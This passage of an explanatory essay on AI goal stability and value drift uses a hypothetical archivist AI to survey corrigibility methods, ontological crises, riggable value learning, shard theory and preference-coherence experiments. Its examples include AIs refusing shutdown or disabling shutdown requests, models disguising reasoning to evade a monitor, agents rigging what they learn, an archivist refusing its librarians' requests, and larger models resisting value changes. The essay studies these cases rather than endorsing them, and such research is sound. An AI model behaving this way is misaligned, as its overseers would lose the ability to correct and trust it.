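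Gallow grants the assumption of a random draw for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing. The probabilities describe an agent we know nothing about, and they aren't forecasts for a real system.

### Goals that accept updates

Designers might also write a goal so that the agent has no reason to protect it from them. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the premise that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to preserve it, and shows how to remove that incentive. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes sent through designated channels. Formally, the best actions must be the same as they would be if the goal were guaranteed to survive those changes.

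In Hudson's example, designers want an AI to go straight to a target on a grid, but to shut down if asked. On the way it must pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Simple rewards and penalties don't produce the behaviour the designers want. By default, the AI goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers penalise refusal, it makes a detour to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests.

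Hudson's method has four parts:

1. The agent can refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to do anything costly, such as walking to the button, to prevent updates from arriving.
2. The new goal scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, even if the agent actually accepts them.
3. The agent receives this score when it chooses the action, and it cares only about the score for its present choice.
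4. It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

The new score is therefore:

new score = expected total under the original goal if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

Suppose the librarians might send the archivist an update that would make it spend less time on preservation. It can start work immediately, or it can first cut the line that carries updates, which takes time. With δ equal to 1, the scores might be:

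| What the archivist does | Original goal (volumes preserved) | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Starts work and refuses updates | 90 | 90 |
| Starts work and accepts updates | 60 | 91 |
| Cuts the line first and refuses updates | 85 | 85 |
| Cuts the line first and accepts updates | 85 | 86 |

The archivist starts work under either goal, but it refuses updates under the original goal and accepts them under the transformed one. Under the transformed goal, it still plans ahead because the score for each action includes all the volumes it would go on to preserve. But it has already received its score by the time an update arrives, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal.

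Hudson proves that this works without any loss of performance for every goal that doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. The performance result assumes that an action's effects don't depend on which goal the agent has when it acts. The method also requires that the agent lose at least a little by interfering with updates. If the archivist could cut the line without losing anything, it would have no reason not to. In small grid worlds, the method produced the intended behaviour. In an experiment with language models, applying it through the prompt alone drastically reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

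An archivist with the transformed goal isn't irrational by anyone's standard if it gives up that goal when the librarians ask, because accepting the update is the best action under that goal. For the same reason, the change isn't value drift. The archivist would still have a reason to prevent a software fault or an arsonist from corrupting its goal, because its other actions rank the same under the transformed goal as under the original.

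### Permission and bias over a long period of thought

In a thousand subjective years, the archivist would have billions of opportunities to abandon its goal. The timing problem implies that it could take any of them without being means-irrational, but doesn't predict how many it will take. It might abandon the goal in the first second or never. More time gives it more opportunities, but something would still have to make it use one.

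Reflection could give an agent a reason to abandon its goal if the agent is also ends-rational. Southan and colleagues leave such agents out of their argument because they think it is trivial to show that these agents might change their goals. For instance, a person who values consistency for its own sake might decide after some thought that it doesn't matter. An agent that can respond to reasons of this kind would have more time to find them in a thousand years than in one, but an archivist that only ever asks how to preserve more books wouldn't look for them.

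The two-in-three figure from Gallow's model measures an observer's uncertainty about what Sia wants, not a chance she takes afresh at every decision. If she kept her desires the first time she faced a choice, she would have the same reason to keep them if she faced exactly that choice a thousand times. But a long life would also bring choices involving new outcomes, and her original desires last only if she keeps them every time. Even a strong bias towards keeping them in each new situation doesn't guarantee that they will last through many. Once her desires have changed, she judges later choices by the new ones, and the bias then favours keeping those.

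## Can thinking change what a goal means without replacing it?

The archivist could refuse for a thousand years to change a word of its goal, "keep the library complete and legible", and still end up running the library in a way its designers would hardly recognise. To act on those words, it has to decide what they cover, and more thought may change that decision even though the words stay the same.

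Suppose the library's old newspapers are crumbling. The archivist can scan them and compress the files, which keeps every printed word but loses the pencil notes in the margins. The library also owns a manuscript whose ink is still sharp, but nobody alive can read the script. Whether the scans and the manuscript are "legible" depends on what the word means.

| What "legible" might mean | Is the compressed scan legible? | Is the manuscript legible? | What the archivist does |
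|---|---|---|---|
| The marks on the original page are clear | No | Yes | Repairs the newspapers and leaves the manuscript alone |
| Someone alive can understand the words, on a page or a screen | Yes | No | Scans the newspapers, lets the paper go, and hires linguists for the manuscript |
| Everything on the page is recoverable in some form | No | Yes | Makes full-quality scans of both and lets the paper go |

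Omohundro's argument for stable goals doesn't help the archivist choose between readings of "legible", because each option's score depends on the reading. If "legible" refers to the original page, losing the paper is a disaster. If it refers to what living people can understand, repairing the paper is a waste of money. Judged by either reading, that reading is the better one to adopt. Once the archivist has settled on one, it has the usual reason to keep it. The problem doesn't come up in Everitt and colleagues' model, because the utility function there already gives a number to every possible situation, which an English sentence doesn't do.

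The archivist's goal may never have had one of these meanings rather than another. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses a well-known example of a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog might have been after a fly, or food, or any small dark moving thing. As long as flies are the only small dark things around, it behaves the same way whichever it was after. Petersen is sympathetic to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that there is no fact about which of these the frog had in mind. On this view, if the frog had sharper senses and a memory for past mistakes, there would be fewer possible interpretations of what it was after.

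When every text in the library was on paper and had living readers, the archivist would have done the same work under all three readings of "legible". The readings called for different work only once the archivist got a scanner and a language died out. If nothing in the archivist favoured one reading beforehand, choosing one fills a gap in the goal without overturning anything. The librarians might still call it drift if they had always meant paper.

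*a semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, claims more broadly that a goal takes on new meaning as the agent's picture of the world grows. To a simple AI, cheese is a shape and a colour in its surroundings, while to a smarter one it may also be a digital asset. One reply is that people can choose a fixed outside point of view and judge the agent's goal from there. In the library, that could be the view of the librarians, who could tell which readings they would accept even if others had come to seem natural to the archivist.

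### When the goal's concepts disappear

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal uses concepts that its improved model of the world no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. Then a quantum model replaces its classical one. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, which may not refer to them at all, so the agent can't tell which states of the world it wants.

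Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. But designers usually care about the world itself, as de Blanc points out, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

He proposes translating the goal instead. In his set-up, each model of the world has a finite number of hidden states. It gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and observations. For each new state, the translation gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The goal then carries over as an average:

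value of a new state = sum over old states of (probability that the new state corresponds to the old state × value of the old state)

To find the probabilities, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly the answer that the new model gives directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict the same observations. A program searches for the pair with the smallest total error.

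De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The program started from random guesses and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column applies it to a goal he didn't consider, standing in the second place from the left.

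| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right-hand end survives because both models have a right-hand end and the agent can see when it is there. The other goal becomes blurred, and the agent would now be half satisfied with the middle of the corridor, which its old model didn't contain. If it translated the old second place into the new model and back, it would get the second place with a probability of only about 0.85.

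The translation isn't unique. The program found several solutions that no small step could improve, so an agent that started its search elsewhere might end up with a different goal. The translation may also depend on the choice to weight errors about states and errors about observations equally. The old goal doesn't determine which translation is right, because it assigns values only to the old states. The method is also impractical for large models, and de Blanc himself calls it ad hoc.

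Few of the concepts used to describe a library are as precise as "the end of a corridor". Suppose the archivist first thinks of the library as volumes on shelves, so "complete" means there are no gaps. After centuries of study, it thinks of the library as a set of texts, and of volumes, scans and quotations as partial copies of them. If the only copy of a book burns but quotations of every page survive elsewhere in the collection, the archivist's old model doesn't determine whether the library is still complete. *AGI and Lock-in* describes shifts in the concepts behind a goal as a source of drift that is especially difficult to handle.

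Designers could also translate the goal before switching the agent on. They would define it on a model they understand, and a program would translate it to every other model the agent might adopt. That would fix the agent's interpretation of the goal before it had thought about anything, but only for the models the designers had included.

### Goals that the agent has to discover

Another approach is to make finding out what is valuable part of the goal. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions and updates them as it acts and observes. When it chooses an action, it scores each possible future by the utility functions that it would consider likely if that future came about:

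value of a future = sum over utility functions of (probability of the utility function, given that future × the utility it assigns to that future)

In an example Petersen quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI that has to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. It might revise its guesses about the contents for centuries. Bostrom says this kind of learning changes the AI's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. The revisions therefore don't count as value drift, even if the AI's behaviour changes completely.

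The archivist's designers might similarly tell it to keep the library legible in the sense the founder intended. Suppose the archivist thinks there is a 60% chance that she meant "on paper", and it is about to open her diary. The chance that the diary contains a passage praising paper is 80% if she did mean paper and 30% if she didn't.

| What the archivist finds | Probability | New estimate that she meant paper | Change |
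|---|---|---|---|
| A passage praising paper | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8 | +0.2 |
| No such passage | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4 | 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3 | −0.3 |

The archivist knows that its estimate will change, and that a rise is more likely than a fall. But the fall would be larger, so the average change is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. The average change is zero for any evidence if the agent is Bayesian, meaning it revises its probabilities by the standard rule used in the table. If the archivist expected the diary to raise its estimate on average, it would already have a reason to raise it. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected change is always zero a martingale.

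The estimate can still move a long way, and after enough documents it may end up near 0 or 1, but it can't keep moving forever. The archivist should expect the squares of all the changes in its estimate to add up to at most 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whether it reads for a year or a thousand years. In a random drift with fixed-size steps, this total would keep growing for as long as the drift continued.

These results describe what the archivist can expect given what it knows. Someone who has already read the diary can predict which way the archivist's estimate will move. Strictly, the results apply only to experience and not to reflection, because an ideal Bayesian agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence. A real archivist hasn't, so it may change its mind just by thinking. But a similar principle is reasonable for reflection. If the archivist can foresee that another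 century of thought will convince it that scans are good enough, it should either accept that now or distrust whatever would convince it.

### When the agent can rig its own learning

Dewey's rule scores a future by the values the agent would have in it, so the agent may prefer futures in which its values are easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this can happen. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A child who learns that banking is the right career gets a reward of 10, while one who learns that medicine is right gets only 1.

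A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right answer depends only on facts outside the agent's control. A process is unriggable if the agent can't push the result in any direction on average, and riggable if it can. The child's process can be any of these, depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | Type of learning | What the choice of parent does |
|---|---|---|
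| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | It may change the answer, but the child can't tell in which direction |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | It decides the career |

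The child's estimate is a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its current value, if the parents either agree or give independent answers. If the child knows that the parents will disagree, it can predict the result because it chooses it.

Rigging can be harmful by every standard the agent is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father, even though asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where both parents would say doctor. It avoided asking either parent and went straight for the banker's money. Still undecided between the careers, it counted its reward as 4.9, but the correct reward was −0.1.

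An unriggable process can also go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent wants that side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win. The chance of wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An agent can therefore reverse its goal without the goal shifting in any predictable direction on average.

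One remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. If designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. It can't affect the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) instead proposes an "indifferent" agent, which has no incentive to steer what it learns.

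The envelope method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires the designers to work out a lot in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers may also have to define words such as "asking" and "parent" for the agent, and those definitions are open to interpretation too.

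An archivist that asks the librarians what "legible" means could be tempted in a similar way. Scanning is easy, and the archivist may know that the deputy librarian likes scans, so it could choose to ask the deputy. Petersen calls the general tendency "thinkful wishing". In wishful thinking, people believe that things are as they want, whereas in thinkful wishing they come to want whatever they can easily have, as when someone decides that the grapes out of reach are probably sour. Over a long life, the archivist would choose many times what to ask and whom, and it could push its interpretation of "legible" in the same direction each time.

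### Completing a goal by coherence

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that interpretation would tend to improve an AI's goals. The argument starts from the point that even "maximise paperclips" is incomplete. An AI with this goal has to decide whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. It also has to decide whether something is still a paperclip if it will never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into more paperclips. Designers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to settle many of them itself.

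It is hard to see how it could do this by learning. If the AI corrects its final goal by some further standard, then that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no further standard, the correction is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, and thinks that coherence offers a way out. An agent can adjust its beliefs and aims until they fit together as well as possible, without treating any of them as beyond revision. On his view, coherence is a strong enough standard to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He then argues that coherence would lead the agent toward ethics:

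1. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Goal-content integrity already implies this.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between the agent's future self and a separate descendant. The agent aims both at its own goals.
3. Its designers aimed it at their goals in the same way. Their purposes therefore help to determine what its goal is.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's. The agent ends up looking for coherence among all of them, which is close to ethical reasoning.

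The third step would already make the AI prefer useful paperclips. By the same reasoning, the archivist would realise that people build libraries to read the books, and would reject the cipher that no visitor can read. Its interpretation might change a great deal over the centuries, but it would usually move closer to what the designers wanted.

Petersen estimates only a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way, partly because the argument needs so many claims to be true together. He accepts the objection that designers might specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, which would leave the AI nothing in its goal to complete. He also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Gibbard used it against the view that coherence alone makes an agent ethical, and the argument's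 steps about descendants and designers are supposed to add what coherence lacks. But Caligula could accept that he has no sharp boundaries and know exactly what his parents hoped for him, and still not care. Coherence requires an agent to reconcile its own aims, and an agent can know someone else's aims without sharing them.

Coherence may also fail to pick out a single answer. Petersen compares this kind of reasoning to planning the seating at a wedding, where the planner scores how well each pair of guests would get on and looks for the arrangement with the highest total score. In general, even a supercomputer can't find the best arrangement in a reasonable time. A planner who settles for a good one may get a different result depending on which guests they seat first. The archivist might reach a different reading of "legible" depending on which arguments it considers first.

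### Three signs of drift

Some changes in a goal's interpretation are appropriate responses to new information, and others are drift. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons to suspect that an AI's values have drifted after it has learned something:

- **Plain contradiction.** The original values were so clearly stated that any sensible listener would see that the AI's present desires conflict with them. An archivist that burns books to save on heating would be a case of this.
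- **Rejection by an earlier version.** A short but faithful summary of what the AI now wants, or of how it reached its conclusion, would convince a less informed version of it that it had broken a rule it never wanted broken. The archivist as it was on its first day would probably react this way on hearing about the cipher.
- **Dependence on irrelevant facts.** The AI's judgement depends on the order in which it met the arguments, or on something else about the process that the AI itself thinks shouldn't matter.

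The last of these is the easiest to test. The librarians could start two copies of the archivist from the same saved state and give them the same ten books about preservation in opposite orders. If one concludes that only paper counts and the other that scans are enough, at least one of them reached its view because of the reading order, which both would consider irrelevant. The experiment wouldn't show which of them, if either, was right. The report suggests using many copies for important decisions, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and letting them discuss the result.

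When an earlier version of the AI judges a later one, its verdict depends on the summary it is given. Some correct conclusions sound absurd without the argument behind them, so the earlier version might reject a change that it would have accepted after hearing everything. But if it hears everything, it may go through the same change. The report's condition that the AI must have broken a rule it never wanted broken helps, because the earlier version then has to look only for a violation instead of judging every new opinion.

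### Arguments that exploit a flaw

Copies that agree can all be wrong. A commenter who discussed the report online imagined a civilisation permanently committed to maximising pleasure. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument convinces the AI because of a flaw in its reasoning, and the new design actually produces something else. The other AIs accept the argument too, because the flaw is widespread in the civilisation. Nobody has changed the stated goal, and hearing the arguments in a different order wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake.

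The danger grows with the number of arguments an agent considers. Suppose one argument in a million is both wrong and able to convince the archivist. At one argument per subjective hour, the archivist would encounter about nine of these in a thousand subjective years. It might encounter more, because it pays most attention to arguments that appear to offer the biggest improvements, and a false argument can appear to offer a bigger improvement than is actually possible.

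More thought also gives the archivist more time to find its mistakes. A defender of the report replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and AIs review it, making permanent error unlikely as long as the reviewers stayed open-minded. But the archivist might do something irreversible before it finds a mistake, such as pulping the newspapers after scanning them. Reviewers who reason differently from the archivist would help more than copies of it, which share its flaws.

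*AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution that feared drift could also stop its AIs from investigating certain arguments, or give up philosophy altogether. The commenter doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably caught every dangerous argument, and added that technical progress often raises philosophical questions of its own. An archivist forbidden to think about what "legible" means would still have to decide what to do with the newspapers before they fell apart.

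## Do minds made by training have goals stable enough to preserve?

The argument for stable goals assumes an agent that already has a final goal. Developers train a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting its parameters until it mostly responds as they want. They don't write a final goal into it, and training doesn't require a separate record of what the model is for. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a LessWrong discussion, accepts that an agent with one fixed goal would resist changes to it. But that doesn't explain why training would produce such an agent.

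### Many dispositions instead of one goal

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have proposed an account of human values with no such goal at its centre. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Many such events produce what Pope and Turner call a shard, an influence on the person's decisions that is active mainly around friends.

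*Shard Theory*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, extends the idea to artificial neural networks. Training that rewards a behaviour strengthens the circuits that produced it, making them more likely to activate on similar inputs. In a large network, some shards may be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with each other. Such negotiation might explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection changes their values.

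Suppose training left the archivist disposed to repair paper when it sees damage, help visitors when they ask, and save money when it reads an invoice. The librarians summarize this behavior as "keep the library complete and legible," but the archivist may contain nothing that corresponds to the whole sentence. If someone offers to change its goal, its answer depends on which of these dispositions the offer activates. Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that judges the offer by a single standard, which this archivist doesn't have.

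One contributor to the LessWrong discussion describes values as a continuous range of possibilities that depends on context and shifts as the system meets new situations. On this view, an AI's values can partly overlap with people's, and the overlap can grow or shrink gradually.

The same contributor thinks a person's existing values can give her reason to adopt new ones. Rules such as "don't steal" and "be nice" aren't enough for her to decide which charity to support. She might turn to classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It gives her a way to choose a charity, but it also has implications for stealing. She therefore looks for cases where it conflicts with her old values, and then amends it, restricts it to charities, or rejects it. If she adopts the amended version, her values have changed, but not by drift, because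 her old values gave her reason to make the change.

### Can the strongest dispositions protect themselves?

Turner argues that dominant shards will try to prevent other shards from becoming more closely tied to reward. For example, a person who cares most about her family and knows how easily people get addicted to gambling stays out of casinos. This takes only one strong disposition and some foresight, not a single final goal.

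According to *peligrietzer's Shortform*, a collection of brief online notes, an agent may not even need foresight to keep its values. Suppose someone takes ketamine before studying maths and finds it very rewarding. That one experience creates a weak disposition to do it again. But it also teaches them that the drug has consequences that a much stronger disposition opposes, so the weak disposition doesn't affect what they do next. Because reinforcement is gradual, an agent can try unfamiliar things fairly freely without losing its values.

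This protects the archivist from some changes. Suppose it throws out a torn book and a visitor praises the tidy shelf, which works as a reward. The archivist's strong disposition to preserve books opposes throwing them out, so the new taste for tidiness doesn't grow. But suppose visitors praise it every week for tidying that doesn't involve throwing out books. Nothing opposes the taste for tidiness then, and after a few centuries it may be as strong as the disposition to preserve books. The archivist could then throw out the next torn book it finds.

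Critics of Turner's argument have raised this problem of slow change, along with several others. A dominant shard may protect itself without protecting the agent's weaker values. *value drift threat models* imagines an AI with a thousand shards, one of which cares about humans in the right way. The other 999 have no obvious reason to protect it. Another critic points out that to stop a reward from strengthening a rival shard, the agent would have to detach its thinking from what is happening when the reward arrives. It could do that if such rewards were rare and predictable, but an agent that did it all day would be useless. The defence also covers only changes that come from reward, whereas an agent with a memory can change through what it reads or concludes.

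People provide some evidence that a mind with many values can be fairly stable. Someone who loses their religion usually still wants to help others, and changes only their beliefs about how. But nobody has observed a human mind after several centuries of continuous thought, and this value may last because the brain keeps rewarding people for making others happy.

### An agent that asks what its goals are

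An agent whose goals are implicit in its parameters may not know what they are. Alignment researchers debated an argument in 2025 that such an agent might investigate and conclude that it had been wrong about them. The argument imagines a well-behaved successor to current language models that works on long tasks and has some lasting memory:

1. To do long tasks well, the agent learns to check whether each subgoal serves the goal above it.
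2. It can ask the same about a user's request. It carries out requests because training made it do so, and it may wonder what higher goal this serves.
3. It can't look up the answer. But misunderstanding a goal makes it harder to achieve, so the agent has a reason to find out.
4. It considers situations unlike any in its training, such as what it would do if it ran the world. Its dispositions may point to answers there that its developers never intended.
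5. It reaches a conclusion, stores it in memory, and acts on it from then on.

Omohundro's argument doesn't rule this out, because the agent believes it is correcting a mistake. Suppose the archivist has always done what the librarians asked. It imagines them asking it to burn the collection and realises that it would refuse. It concludes that its goal was always to protect the books, and starts to refuse smaller requests that would mean losing a few of them.

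One objection is that thinking about a goal doesn't give an agent the power to drop it. People can question whether they want to be thirsty, but they go on being thirsty. A language model can't reason its way out of producing text, and following instructions may be almost as hard for it to stop, because developers have used enormous amounts of computing power to train models to do it. The argument's defender replied that hunger strikers adopt a goal through reasoning and hold to it despite one of their strongest drives, sometimes until they die. The critic thought that nearly all hunger strikers still drink. Reflection can evidently override some deep dispositions more easily than others, and it isn't known how easily it can override instruction-following.

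Training might also discourage an agent from changing its goals, since an agent that switches goals halfway through a task usually fails it. But training can penalise switching only when it happens. Once the model rarely switches, further training does little more to strengthen its resistance, which is then just enough for the situations in training. Developers could also monitor the agent's written reasoning and block thoughts about changing its goals. They would have to catch nearly all of them, because an agent with a memory may need to decide only once that its goals should change.

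A more hopeful reply is that a kind agent will settle on kind goals, as a kind ten-year-old usually becomes a kind adult. The defender doubts the comparison because a child's brain keeps producing empathy and social reward while the child learns and reasons, and language models have no equivalent mechanism. But the defender accepts that reasoning might only settle the details of a goal, or that the agent might decide it has no overall goal and doesn't need one. The argument is a reason for an agent to examine its goals, but we can't predict from it what the agent will find.

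### Stepping back and preference cycles

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, had already looked for early signs of this kind of instability. They define "stepping back" as abandoning a strategy that isn't working and returning to a higher-level goal to choose a different strategy. Suppose the archivist wants to mend the roof with slates, to dry out the east wing and so preserve the collection. If it can't get slates, it should step back and consider other ways to mend the roof.

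An ideal planner would step back to some level of its plan exactly when replanning from there, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back too early wastes time working out the same plan again, while waiting too long wastes time on a plan it would have dropped. This rule applies at every level, including the top. Lucassen and colleagues call an agent's preferences unstable if it would modify its high-level preferences on examining them. The better such an agent gets at planning, the more likely it is to examine them, so improving its planning could make it misaligned as well as more useful.

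People are a partial counterexample. They readily reconsider a failed search for a light switch, but may spend years on a degree they no longer need. One explanation is that people reconsider when something fails, and life plans seldom fail outright. An AI doing difficult research would fail often, so it might question its higher-level goals more often.

Lucassen and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 step back and reconsider their approach to a problem. The models had to solve quadratic equations by trying factoring first, then switching to the quadratic formula if necessary. The researchers interrupted the working at intervals to ask whether to change approach. A good planner should answer "yes" more often just before it switches and less often afterward. GPT-4's "yes" answers became more frequent before the switch, but GPT-3.5-turbo's showed no such pattern.

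This result is less solid than it sounds. Different wordings of the question produced significantly different answers, and the researchers had to choose a wording arbitrarily. They also intended to use only equations that don't factor, but both sample transcripts in the paper contain equations that do. In one transcript, GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly found the roots 13 and 3 before it recommended trying something else.

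A second experiment tested planning under uncertainty, using three levers that gave average rewards of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst of the four models tested, but none of the three GPT-4 versions did best throughout or reliably settled on the best lever.

The experiment on preferences looked for cycles, like the one that keeps Omohundro's agent moving between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Lucassen and colleagues used Dominion, a game in which players build a deck of cards. They drew six cards at random, asked the model which card it preferred in each pair, and searched its answers for cycles. They then showed the model a cycle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. Across 50 sets of cards for each of six wordings, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 also always chose to remove the cycle, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

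Removing a cycle from an agent's preferences can change its priorities a great deal. Suppose the archivist prefers repairing old books to buying new ones, buying new ones to opening in the evenings, and opening in the evenings to repairing old books. It can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each choice puts a different activity first.

| Preference it reverses | Resulting order of priorities |
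|---|---|
| Evenings over repairs | Repairs, purchases, evenings |
| Repairs over purchases | Purchases, evenings, repairs |
| Purchases over evenings | Evenings, repairs, purchases |

Each repair gives the archivist a different top priority, and its old preferences don't determine which repair to choose. Once it has chosen one, it can use the resulting ordering to reject the other two.

Lucassen and colleagues conclude that preference instability increases with scale, but this refers only to GPT-4's greater readiness to remove the preference cycles it was shown. GPT-4 also had fewer cycles, which makes "instability" an odd description, though they admit that the lower number is hard to interpret. The cards are only a means of winning the game, so removing a cycle among them is closer to correcting a mistake than to changing a final goal. Two models, both now several generations old, are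 also too few to establish a trend. In September 2025, a researcher looked for other experiments on agents reasoning about their own goals and found none that tested the question directly.

### Do larger models have coherent values?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

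They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility and a variance, which allows for inconsistent answers:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((average utility of x − average utility of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the fraction into a probability. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and each variance is 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

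The fit improved as models got larger. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, which matches the drop in cycles from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. A simple statistical tool also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, with greater accuracy in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

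Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models would accept changes to their values. When a model preferred one outcome to another, they described a future in which that preference was reversed and measured how much the model valued that future. Some reversals were minor because the model valued the two outcomes almost equally, while others would overturn a strong preference. The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between the size of a reversal and how much the model values the future containing it. The score fell as models got larger, so larger models were more averse to losing their strongest preferences. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean present-day models actively resist changes to their values.

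The preservation argument predicts this pattern for an agent that is becoming coherent, and the pattern counts against the view that trained models are only a jumble of unrelated dispositions. But allowing only "A" or "B" as answers leaves no room for indifference or incomparable options, so a model's answers may look more decisive than its values are. Many dispositions from the same training data could also produce consistent answers together, without a separately stored goal. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utilities resemble each other because the models share training data. The internal activity that predicts a choice also may not cause it.

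In another experiment, they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. So a model's preferences can be coherent and still change with further training.

### Early change or continuing change

Even an agent without a stable goal may have a reason to become stable. The LessWrong discussion gives the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Human Alice would like to lock up the werewolf or cure herself, and the werewolf would like to keep control too. If neither can win, both may prefer a permanent compromise to undoing each other's work every month. An agent whose goals keep changing is in a similar position. At each moment it would like its current goals to last, so its past and future selves agree that the changes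 should stop but disagree about which goals to keep.

This suggests that change would come early, while the agent reconciles its values, and then stop. The 2025 argument about language-model agents also allows for this. An agent with several open-ended goals can't pursue them all at full effort, and any of them might be lost later, so it has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking. But it also has a reason to make sure the ranking is right before making it permanent, so trying to become stable could lead it to examine its goals and change them. In one informal conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 proposed preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, but a single conversation is weak evidence, and the proposal came after many leading questions about those goals.

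*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a plan for training an AI to make diamonds, relies on this pattern. Early in training, the developers would get the AI to value diamonds above all else, and they would keep that value dominant until the AI could manage its own value drift. The AI would then lock in values centred on diamonds. The plan works only if the AI still values diamonds most when it gains that ability.

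The opposing prediction is that values keep changing for as long as the agent learns. New situations call for new values, new rewards strengthen old dispositions, and developers keep training their systems on new data. An agent may also never merge its dispositions into one goal. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggests that if an agent's parts compete for computing resources as in a market, nothing necessarily pushes them towards a single utility function.

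| | Change comes early, then stops | Change continues with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of change | Conflicts among existing values | New experience and further training |
| What ends it | A settled ranking that the agent can protect | An end to learning |
| The archivist after 10 subjective years, compared with its first day | Possibly very different | Somewhat different |
| After 1,000 years, compared with year 10 | Almost the same | Different again |
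| Effect of cutting off new books and visitors after year 10 | Little | Change slows or stops |

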